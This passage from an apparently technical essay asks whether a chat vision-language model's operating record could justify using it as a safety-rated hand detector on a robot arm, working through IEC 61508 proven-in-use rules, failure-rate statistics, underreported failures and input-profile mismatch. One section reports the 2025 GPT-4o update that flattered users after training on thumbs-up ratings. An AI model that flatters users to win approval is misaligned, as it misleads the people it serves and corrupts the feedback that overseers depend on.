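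Their brief argument for accepting proven in use is that many safety standards already accept the concept. A better argument is that Route 2S rests mainly on how an element has performed, so it should matter less whether a programmer or a training process produced it. IEC TS 61508-3-1 also does not exclude learned software from its scope.

This argument works for some networks. Suppose a manufacturer installs 200 identical packing cells, each with the same camera, lamp, processor and frozen network, and fits each with a light curtain that records every hand the network misses. After a year, the manufacturer has evidence about one function in nearly constant conditions, with an independent check on failures. It could reasonably show an assessor that evidence when proposing to rely on the network in the next cell.

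The chat record has none of these advantages. Using the same binary and processor keeps the element the same, but its failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs, which can still differ. Morikawa and Matsubara's requirements for proven in use do not include a match between the old and new conditions of use, although they observe elsewhere in the paper that a network's predictions can vary with the input and the external environment.

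Two of their other observations also count against the claim. They write that engineers struggle to specify a learned component's requirements, preconditions, inputs and outputs, yet both IEC texts require a specification. They also argue that traditional tests based on equivalence classes, meaning groups of inputs a program should handle alike, do not work for learned components. The partitioning that the IEC recommends for proven-in-use records relies on much the same idea.

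Over a few years, the parcels change, the warehouse buys different gloves and the lamps age, while a frozen network stays the same. ISO/IEC warn that such drift can make a model less reliable even after thorough testing, and that developers usually respond by retraining or updating it. A maker who retrains the network can no longer use its operating record as evidence, but without retraining, that record comes from conditions that have partly changed.

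### The third edition and its classes of AI

The IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. It registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. In mid-November, the IEC still listed Part 3 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page forecasts publication in early 2027. Its timetable is only a rough guide, because it dates the draft for vote to 2026, though that draft circulated in February 2025.

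The new edition moves the requirements of IEC TS 61508-3-1 into clause 7 of Part 3 and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4, the grades that correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC has also revised Annex D of Part 7, which covers proven in use, adding new wording, explanations and examples. Its list of the main changes to Part 2 doesn't include any change to the proven-in-use clause. The higher grades don't help the case for the arm, because the problem there is whether use in chat matches use at the bin. If the committee has kept the matching requirements as strict as they were in 2016, the maker will also no longer be able to argue that only the looser wording in Part 2 is binding.

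The edition adds few requirements for AI. According to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, its treatment of AI is limited to references to outside guidance. The drafts do, however, sort algorithms into "software technology classes", which IEC defines in Part 4. For details they refer to ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which describes the classes as follows:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
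- Class II is technology that those standards cover only in part, but for which engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III is technology for which no such additional methods are known.

The software that executes a VLM can belong to class I, but ISO/IEC consider deep learning models more likely to fall in class II or III. Whether the arm's network falls in class II or III depends on whether suitable extra methods exist. ISO/IEC propose tests that start from the hazard analysis. There should be enough test pictures, they should cover each dangerous situation and its reasonable variations, and the network should give stable results on pictures that people would group together. The arm's maker could attempt these tests for hands in one kind of bin.

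ISO/IEC also rely on checks of the training data and process, because testing a learned model is never complete. The maker cannot do those checks on a backbone that someone else trained with little documentation, so class III is the safer assumption for a public VLM. A small hand detector that the maker trained on well-documented images could reasonably be placed in class II.

Whether the standard applies could depend on the algorithm's class. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is a companion to TR 5469, a technical report, which describes methods but cannot impose requirements. Under the draft wording, a class II hand detector with a perfect operating record would still have to meet TS 22440.

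Class III is missing from that list, although a note allows SILs to apply to the hardware that runs a class III algorithm. IEC's draft of Part 3 includes class III, so the two drafts were inconsistent. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI but doesn't name the classes. If the final Part 1 still omits class III, a public VLM in that class would fall outside the standard's stated scope, and Route 2S would not change that.

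#### How the network's job changes the requirements

ISO/IEC also assign AI a usage level based on its role in the system. A network that can decide on its own to stop the arm is at level A1, which covers automated decisions inside a safety system. For class III technology at this level, the 2024 report identified no known set of methods that reduces the risk enough.

The design with a laser scanner looks better, but it may still raise questions about the policy. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and ISO/IEC's example is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A policy that keeps reaching towards the worker would make the scanner act more often. ISO/IEC give the same negative answer for class III at level C as at A1. Existing standards suffice for every class only at level D, where separation prevents the AI from affecting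 the safety function. The maker can strengthen the case for level D by choosing a scanner that stays dependable at the highest rate of interventions the arm could physically cause.

A VLM could also be used only during development, for example to label hands in the pictures used to train a smaller detector. ISO/IEC assign such uses to level B. A history of use fits better here, because IEC 61508 already recognises increased confidence from use for development tools, and the draft of Part 3 includes a clause on their usage history. It is uncertain whether an assessor would extend this from compilers to a VLM. But people can check the labels before training a detector on them, which they cannot do with an answer that must stop an arm in a fraction of a second.

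## Counting hours and failures

Even if the assessor ignored every mismatch between chat and the parcel bin, the record would still have to be long enough. The required length depends on the number of dangerous failures during the hours of use and the confidence the assessor wants. A short formula relates these quantities and reproduces the hours that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require.

### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

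When there are many failures, an engineer can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the example of ten failures in 100 million hours, which suggests a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With no failures, the division gives a rate of zero, which is hard to believe of any program.

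The engineer can instead ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If failures arrive at random with a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Take a program with a rate of 10⁻⁶, one failure per million hours on average. It has a 37% chance of getting through a million hours without failing, but only a 5% chance of getting through three million. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for the rate gives

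e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3.0 / T

After T hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. The remaining 5% is the chance that a program with a failure rate of exactly 3/T would still run for T hours without a failure. For 99% confidence the numerator rises to 4.6, and for 70% it falls to 1.2.

If there were f failures, the engineer adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to f. The chi-squared distribution, which textbooks tabulate and spreadsheets include, gives the same answer in one step:

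λ < χ²(CL; 2f + 2) / 2T

CL is the confidence level, and χ²(CL; 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom is below with probability CL. With no failures and 95% confidence it is 5.99, and half of that is the 3.0 above. One failure raises the numerator to 4.7, two raise it to 6.3, and ten raise it to 17. A single failure doesn't rule out a claim, but the maker needs almost 60% more hours to support the same rate.

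### Required hours in the two standards

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 lists the failure-free hours for each SIL at 95% and 99% confidence. Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 covers proven in use and requires only 70% confidence. Its limits on the incident rate are 1 FIT (one failure in a billion hours) for ASIL D and 10 FIT for ASIL C, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

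| Level | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours at 70% | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ | | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ | | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ | | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ | | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | | |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | | |

Every entry follows from the formula. The 2018 paper also lists 100 FIT for ASIL B and 1,000 FIT for ASIL A, but a maker should check both against the standard, because a tenfold error in the limit changes the hours tenfold.

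The standards differ in which failures they count as well as in confidence level. Analog Devices points out that IEC 61508 uses the calculation to show that systematic faults are rare enough, while ISO 26262 uses it for random and systematic failures together.

SIL 2 covers failure rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and Annex D works from the stricter end of that band. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) instead uses the lenient end for SIL 1, dividing 3 by 10⁻⁵ to get a minimum of 300,000 hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end throughout and arrives at three million hours for SIL 2. Analog Devices suggests that the stricter choice makes sense because the software is only one part of the safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted rate. That reasoning fits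 the arm, where the camera and the drive electronics can also fail, so the required figure is 3 × 10⁷ hours.

Annex D has a separate column for functions that have to act less than once a year, and it counts demands (the occasions when the function must act) instead of hours. Analog Devices derives this column by dividing the hours by 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, and converts 30 million hours to 30,000 demands. The correct result is 3,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also gives 3,000 for a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, the strict end of SIL 2 in this mode. Using the larger number would do no harm except to require ten times as much testing. The column doesn't apply to the arm, because the worker reaches into the bin many times a day.

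Some standards recommend operating hours that have little to do with the formula. Schäbe and Braband cite EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, which recommends a million operating hours for SIL 3 and SIL 4, with at least two years of experience. With no failures in a million hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only in the SIL 1 band. The standard also calls for a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes, which presumably have to supply the remaining evidence for the higher levels.

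### When the formula applies

The formula assumes that failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. Unpredictable inputs can give a fixed program a failure rate, but they don't by themselves make its failures a Poisson process. Schäbe and Braband justify the Poisson assumption by treating each fault as the source of its own stream of failures. A 1963 theorem by Grigelionis shows that many such streams add up to very nearly a Poisson process if each is rare and independent of the others.

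The theorem gives the assessor conditions to check:

- The inputs must come from outside in an effectively random way, and they must be typical of the intended use.
- Conditions must stay constant, so a program with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.
- Each fault must cause failures only rarely, and different faults must do so independently.
- Somebody must be able to observe every failure and must record it, together with all the time in use and out of service.

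Chat requests look fairly random because hundreds of millions of people choose their pictures and questions separately, but they are not fully independent. When a picture spreads online, many people ask about it in the same week, which adds hours without adding much variety. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a nuclear power plant's protection system as their example. They found that an assessor who wrongly assumes independence can reach an extremely optimistic result, because a program with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long run of related tests.

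Ladkin and Littlewood also require that a program's response to an input not depend on what happened earlier, unless the record treats the whole sequence as one input. In their example, a client wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. Because an operating system carries its internal state forward, the only sensible unit is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any run repeats another. The client therefore has far fewer independent trials than the number of hours would imply. In chat, the corresponding unit is a conversation, though some services remember facts about a user between conversations, which links separate conversations as well.

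#### The Therac-25

Schäbe and Braband apply the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They assume 20 machine-years of operation, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments. If half of these took place before the first overdose in June 1985, the manufacturer could have claimed 50,000 treatments without a dangerous failure. Schäbe and Braband count these as 50,000 operating hours, so the claim would have fallen far short of the 300,000 hours they require for SIL 1.

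Their conclusion is right, but they counted each treatment as an hour. On their own assumptions, and with an eight-hour day, the machines would have run for about 20,000 hours before the first overdose, so the claim was even weaker. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and count every treatment as a demand on a safety function. The limit would then be 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment. On a chart published by PR electronics, an instrument maker, that value falls in SIL 4 for functions that act less than once a year. A machine that treats 20 patients a day doesn't belong in that category, but a hurried reader might miss this.

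The limit per treatment didn't hold either. On the same assumptions, six overdoses occurred in the next 50,000 treatments, twice the rate that the clean record seemed to allow. Changes to the software may have contributed. The operators may have too, because one of the faults appeared only if they entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and they needed practice to type that fast. The way they used the program became more dangerous as they became more skilled, which breaks the condition that circumstances stay constant.

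### The sum for a chat service

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each spend six minutes a week chatting with it, they accumulate 1.2 × 10⁸ hours every week. At that rate, they reach the 3 × 10⁷ hours for SIL 2 in 42 hours, and the totals for ASIL D in ten weeks and SIL 4 in 25 weeks.

The six-minute figure is an assumption and is probably low. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on an economics working paper, reports that more than 700 million weekly users sent over 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. That is about 26 messages each, so six minutes would leave about 14 seconds to type each message and read the reply.

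Every update restarts the count, but a widely used model can still collect enough hours between updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in its first year. A version that serves 1.2 billion people for ten weeks collects 1.2 × 10⁹ hours, 40 times the SIL 2 total.

The weakness comes partly from counting in hours. As Analog Devices notes, software failures don't really depend on time. Suppose the worker reaches into the bin 20 times an hour. A rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour then means that the network may miss one reach in 200 million. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, the maker would need 600 million reaches without a miss. Hours spent using the network for other tasks, such as writing a cover letter, add no reaches to that total.

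### What counts as a failure

The sum also falsely assumes that nothing went wrong. Even before robot training, Qwen3-VL-4B got roughly one in nine of the yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures wrong. The largest chat models are probably better, and people may ask easier questions than a benchmark does. But even if a chat model answered only one picture question in 1,000 wrongly, and only 1% of the 18 billion weekly messages were picture questions, it would give 180,000 wrong answers a week. That is about 2.6 × 10⁻³ failures per hour over the 7 × 10⁷ hours that 700 million people generate at six minutes each, or 26,000 times the rate that Annex D uses for SIL 2.

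With 180,000 failures, the chi-squared upper limit on the failure rate is less than half a percent above failures divided by hours, so a longer record would only confirm the same unacceptable rate more precisely.

A supporter of the claim would object that most of those answers have nothing to do with hands, and that misreading a menu price is not a dangerous failure for a robot arm. This is fair, but if the maker counts only missed hands as failures, it must also count only the occasions when the model had to find a hand. Taking the failures from those few requests and the hours from all of ChatGPT would produce a very low failure rate for any model, however bad it was at finding hands.

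The maker has to define a dangerous failure before counting anything. On the arm, it follows from the specification that a failure is dangerous when a hand is in view and the stop signal comes late or not at all. Chat has no exact equivalent, because a description that leaves out a hand may be a failure or a reasonable summary. The maker needs a rule for such cases that doesn't depend on whether the result helps the claim.

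A hand detector can also fail in two ways. A false alarm stops the arm needlessly, which costs money, while a missed hand can injure someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not the type of failure. Their illustrative log covers 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor in a driverless car, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records the types, the formula limits missed dangers to 6.3 in 50,000 decisions, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per decision. If it doesn't, anywhere from zero to all four of the failures could be missed dangers, and the limit could be between 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per decision.

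Counting all four as missed dangers is safe with the simple formula, but Salako and Muhammad show that this kind of caution can fail in a more refined analysis. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes only the prior beliefs an assessor can support with evidence and derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Leaving the failure types out of the data still sometimes led to dangerously optimistic claims, because the method guarantees caution only with respect to the evidence it receives. A thumbs-down in a chat log contains even less detail than a failure recorded without its type.

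Makers sometimes try to avoid the problem by correcting each fault and restarting the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the correction changed nothing. Under the chi-squared formula for SIL 2, a maker who restarts needs 3 × 10⁷ new hours, while one who keeps the failure needs 4.7 × 10⁷ hours in total. Keeping the failure is therefore stricter if it happened within about the first 17 million hours, and more lenient if it happened later. Neither rule fits a chat model well, since developers respond to a bad answer by retraining, which can change the model's behaviour on every other input.

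### Failures that nobody reports

Even if nobody had ever reported a missed hand, there could have been misses that nobody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mathematics applies to all real failures, noticed or not, so an assessor may use it only if failure detection is perfect. That condition is hard to meet even for industrial equipment. According to Analog Devices, people don't report failures with minor consequences, other parts of the system can hide a failure, and software glitches often vanish before anyone can reproduce them.

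If people report each dangerous failure with probability r, independently of the others, reports arrive at a rate of rλ. After T hours without a report, the assessor can conclude only that rλ is below 3/T, so λ is below 3/(rT). This is the same bound that rT failure-free hours with complete reporting would give. The table applies it to a year of ChatGPT use at six minutes per user per week, a total of 6.2 × 10⁹ hours, assuming that nobody reported a dangerous failure during that year.

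| Share of dangerous failures reported | Effective hours | Upper limit on the rate, per hour | Highest level in Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.2 × 10⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 × 10³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | none |

If users report one in every 10,000 failures, a year of use by more than a billion people counts as about 620,000 hours. At that rate, the service would need 48 years to reach the total hours required for SIL 2.

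The true share of failures that users report is unknown, and it surely varies by type of failure. A user who gets a translation in the wrong language will probably complain, but a user who asks what is in a box has no reason to complain if the answer omits a hand. For that omission, which is the failure that matters for the arm, the reported share could be far below one in a million.

Measuring the share of failures that users report would make the reports unnecessary. The publisher could search stored conversations for failures and check how many of them users had reported. But if users report one failure in 10,000, the publisher would have to find about 30,000 failures before it could expect to see three reports, and by then the search would already have shown how often the model fails.

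A record with no failures can therefore mean several things. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two unwelcome explanations. The inputs may all have been easy, or the check that decides whether an output is correct may be missing failures. An assessor needs separate evidence to rule these out. The paper adds that a few failures can help to overcome the pessimism these doubts create. For example, a log with three missed hands among millions of correct detections would at least show that a missed hand could be noticed.

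### The records of chat services

The most obvious record of failures is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings measure whether the user was satisfied, but the user of a hand detector would need to know whether the answer was correct. OpenAI considers the ratings informative and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A missing thumbs-down is even less informative, because most people who receive a bad answer can ask again without rating it.

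OpenAI has also used the ratings in training. In the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which favoured answers like the ones users had approved. This is a problem for using the ratings as a failure record, because training can reduce complaints by making answers either more correct or more agreeable, and the number of complaints doesn't distinguish between the two.

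In this instance the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. None of its formal checks caught the fault. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

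This partly supports the case for crediting operational evidence, since two days of monitoring real use exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But that fault showed up in a very large number of conversations at once, and a rare error on gloves in poor light would not.

The episode also shows that counting hours can mislead. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each spent six minutes a week on it, they would have used the faulty version for nearly 3 × 10⁷ hours in the four days or so before OpenAI withdrew it. A model that OpenAI itself considered unfit for release would thus have accumulated almost the whole SIL 2 total.

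Public databases of AI incidents can't be used to calculate failure rates. They depend largely on news reports and on people who submit cases, so they collect events that caused visible harm or embarrassment, not failures such as an incomplete description of a photograph. They also don't record hours of use, so even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a rate.

An assessor would expect something closer to the complaint system of an industrial supplier. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) lists minimum evidence for instruments in safety systems, including a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, the device's recorded hours in use, firmware revision records, and proof that somebody regularly updates and reviews the data. For example, when a pressure transmitter fails, a plant engineer sends it back to the supplier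 with its serial number. The supplier tests it and records which firmware it ran and whether the failure would have hidden a dangerous pressure. The plant also tests its transmitters at fixed intervals, so it finds failures that no real emergency has exposed.

A chat publisher could supply the revisions and hours, since it presumably knows which model version answered each request and when. It has no equivalent of the periodic test, and nobody sorts the wrong answers by whether they would be safe or dangerous in a robot, because the publisher doesn't know about the robot. Schäbe and Braband concede that their examples assume a working complaint system and leave that question for separate discussion, though it is probably the most important one for chat.

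The publisher could instead have people examine a sample of the pictures, but the same arithmetic determines the sample size. To support a rate of one miss in 200 million, reviewers would need to check 600 million pictures with hands in them and find no miss. At five seconds a picture, that would keep more than 400 people busy for a year. The reviewers would also overlook some hands, almost certainly more often than once in 200 million, so failure detection would still be imperfect.

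## Whether a failure rate measured in chat applies to a robot

Suppose the publisher paid for all that checking and obtained an accurate failure rate for the pictures people send to its chat service. The arm's maker would like to use the same rate, but it may not hold for the arm because it depends on the pictures users chose as well as on the model. This is why the IEC requires matching inputs and frequencies, and a short calculation shows how much a mismatch can matter.

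### One model, two failure rates

Sort the pictures into kinds, so that each picture belongs to exactly one. Street signs could be one kind, plates of food another, and close views of a workspace with a partly hidden person a third. Let p_k be the share of pictures that belong to kind k, and let θ_k be the probability that the model fails on a picture of that kind. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen picture is the sum over all kinds:

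P = Σ p_k θ_k

The shares p_k form the operational profile. Each kind contains many different pictures, and θ_k is the fraction of them on which the model fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the same sum over individual inputs, so the failure probability of a fixed program is the combined share of the inputs on which it fails.

The maker runs the same model as the chat service, so assume for now that θ_k stays the same. The shares still change, because the arm's camera supplies different pictures. This invented example has only two kinds:

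| Kind of picture | Probability of failure | Share in chat | Share on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close workspace views with a partly hidden person | 5% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Everything else | 0.01% | 99.9% | 40% |
| Overall probability of failure | | 0.015% | 3% |

The failure rate in chat is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. On the robot, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻². The same model, with unchanged weights, fails about 200 times as often on the robot.

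The chat average also changes little when the model gets worse on the pictures that matter most for the robot. If an update doubled the failure probability on close views to 10%, the chat rate would rise from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which a publisher might dismiss as noise. The robot's rate would double to 6%.

A new use can also lower the failure rate. A robot that saw a partly hidden person in only one picture in 10,000 would have a failure rate of about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, lower than the chat service's. This doesn't lower the arm's rate, because only pictures with a hand in view count toward it.

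Developers may make the mismatch worse by fixing the faults their users meet most often. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2, so a developer with limited time should fix the second. The faults that remain after years of chat are therefore mostly ones that chat seldom triggers, and a robot working above a parcel bin could trigger every week a fault that chat triggers once in 5,000 years.

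### How much worse the robot can be

The maker can put a limit on the robot's failure rate without knowing θ_k for any kind of picture. Let c_k be the share of kind k in chat and r_k its share on the robot. Multiplying and dividing each term by c_k gives

P_robot = Σ r_k θ_k = Σ (r_k / c_k) × c_k θ_k ≤ M × P_chat

where M is the largest of the ratios r_k / c_k. The inequality holds because no ratio exceeds M, and the terms c_k θ_k add up to the chat rate. In the example, M is 0.6 / 0.001 = 600, so the robot fails on at most 9% of pictures. The true figure is 3%, because the limit allows for the possibility that every chat failure came from close views, when only a third did.

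This limit is too loose to be useful for the arm. If the maker wants no more than one miss in 200 million pictures and M is 600, the chat service would have to fail less than once in 120 billion.

#### Records without failures

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives the corresponding limit for a system that has passed every test. The paper focuses on nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. Testers simulate different classes of plant incident. Britain's Sizewell B power station put its system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands.

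As with hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after N failure-free tests is about 3/N if the tests match the operational profile. If the profile changes, Bishop and Povyakalo divide each class's share of the new profile by its share of the tests and multiply the limit by the largest result. Discarding surplus tests until the rest match the new profile gives the same limit. The class tested least relative to its new share determines how many tests remain.

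In one numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of real demands, it becomes 51 times as common in use as in the tests, so the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as about 59. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 demands to about one in 20, or one in 25 by a more exact calculation.

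The evidence from a chat log shrinks in the same way. If a model handled ten million chat pictures without a failure, and 10,000 of them were close views, that record would count as about 16,700 pictures for the robot in the earlier example.

#### Pictures that chat never contains

If chat contains no pictures of some kind, c_k is zero, and the calculation gives no limit for that kind. The model could fail on every such picture without adding a failure to the chat record. A camera on the arm's gripper could produce such pictures, for instance of a moving glove five centimetres from the lens with a parcel covering the fingers.

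Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose the cautious assumption that a learned component always fails on inputs outside the scope of its tests. The overall failure probability is then at most q(1 − u) + u, where u is the share of such inputs and q is the failure probability within the scope. Their example is a recogniser that may miss no more than 0.2% of German stop signs. If 0.05% of its use falls outside the scope, for example because the driver has crossed into France, the tests must show a failure rate of at most about 0.15% within the scope.

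For the arm, u (the share of frames unlike anything in the chat log) would alone have to stay below one in 200 million. Kläs and colleagues point out that engineers usually can't derive this share from statistics alone and need expert judgement. An expert might sensibly estimate it at one in 1,000, but nobody can credibly estimate one in 200 million by judgement.

#### Choosing the kinds

All of these limits assume that θ_k is the same in both uses, which depends on how the maker sorts pictures into kinds. Treating "pictures with a hand" as one kind makes M look small, because chat contains plenty of them, but that kind would include both a sharp photograph of someone's new ring and a blurred glove behind a box. The model probably fails on these at very different rates, and chat and the bin would contain them in different proportions, so θ_k would differ too.

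Dividing inputs into narrower kinds makes the assumption more believable, but many of those kinds then have no examples in the chat data. Comparing the model's results on robot scenes with its results on ordinary photographs can show how much its performance varies within a kind.

### How a robot's use of the model differs

The differences between chat and the arm affect different parts of the calculation:

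| Difference | What happens on the arm | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position and motion | An overhead or gripper camera records odd angles, blur and half-visible hands | The shares p_k change, and some kinds are missing from chat |
| Continuous frames | The model receives several nearly identical pictures a second | Failures are no longer independent |
| Deadline | A correct answer that arrives late is a failure | θ_k rises |
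| No person checks the answer | Each wrong answer can reach the drives | More of the failures do harm |
| An action module reads the network's activations | There is no text to judge | The maker has to measure θ_k again |
| Meaning of failure | A missed hand matters, and clumsy wording doesn't | θ_k can rise or fall |

A poor detector can look excellent if its errors on consecutive frames are assumed to be independent. Suppose a worker holds a hand still in the bin for two seconds while the arm checks six frames a second. If the model missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it missed all 12 would be 0.05¹², or about 2 in 10 quadrillion. But the frames are nearly identical, so a model that misses the first will probably miss the rest, and the chance of missing the hand in all 12 could be close to 5%. The maker can't learn from chat records where between these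 extremes the arm falls, because people rarely send a dozen nearly identical pictures in two seconds.

Repeated frames are also weaker test evidence. Salako and Zhao derived conservative limits for failure-free tests that allow for doubts about independence, so an assessor can still use such data but has to decide how strong those doubts should be.

Chat users often catch a model's mistakes before acting on them. If they catch nine out of ten, a model that gives 150 wrong answers per million causes trouble only 15 times. If no one checks the answers before a robot arm acts on them, all 150 can cause trouble. A chat service's safety record reflects its users' checking as well as the model's answers, so the record can be good even if the model makes mistakes fairly often.

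The limit M × P_chat holds only if anything that would be a failure on the robot also counts as one in chat. The publisher would therefore have to judge the chat pictures by the arm's definition of failure, as though each had come from the camera above the bin.

### Ariane 5

Engineers lost a rocket by reusing software where the inputs were different. Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements for the flight computer, ran software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, at roughly 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

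The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligned the system on the launch pad. The routine had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had specified this more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane models, so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, and the Board presumes that the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

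The routine calculated a value that grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 moved sideways much faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number that the program's 16-bit integer could hold. The program treated the error like a hardware fault and shut down its processor. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated it as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

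Ariane 4 never reached velocities that high at this stage of flight, so their share in the formula was zero. On Ariane 5 their share was close to one, and the program failed on all of them. Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked correctly on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, including those after 1996. From that record, the failure probability would be at most 2.6% per mission at 95% confidence, but the unit failed on the first flight of Ariane 5. They conclude that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument based on operating experience with Ariane 4.

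The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal value unprotected because they believed that either physical limits or a wide safety margin would prevent an overflow. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

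The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also found that a ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped this in 1992. The Board saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) included simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

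The Ariane 5 fault was easier to find in advance than a fault in the robot arm's VLM. An engineer with the new trajectory could have calculated the largest value and compared it with 32,767, the limit of the 16-bit integer that overflowed. No single number in a VLM marks the point where it stops recognising hands. One realistic test would also have exposed the overflow, because it would have occurred every time. A network that misses 5% of partly hidden hands passes a single test with such a hand 19 times out of 20.

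### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators have decided in some detail when operating experience from one installation can serve as evidence for software in another. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) gives the agreed positions of 11 regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries. The 2026 revision updated the chapter on operating experience and states that the positions still apply to robotics and to AI, including machine learning, when nuclear plants consider using them.

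The main points on operating experience are:

- Operating experience alone does not provide enough evidence to justify a safety system.
- The functions and input profiles, including data ranges and rates, must be demonstrably the same as in the installations that supplied the data.
- Credit can be of no other kind than the credit from factory or site tests, and it does not count as evidence of good design or proper functionality.
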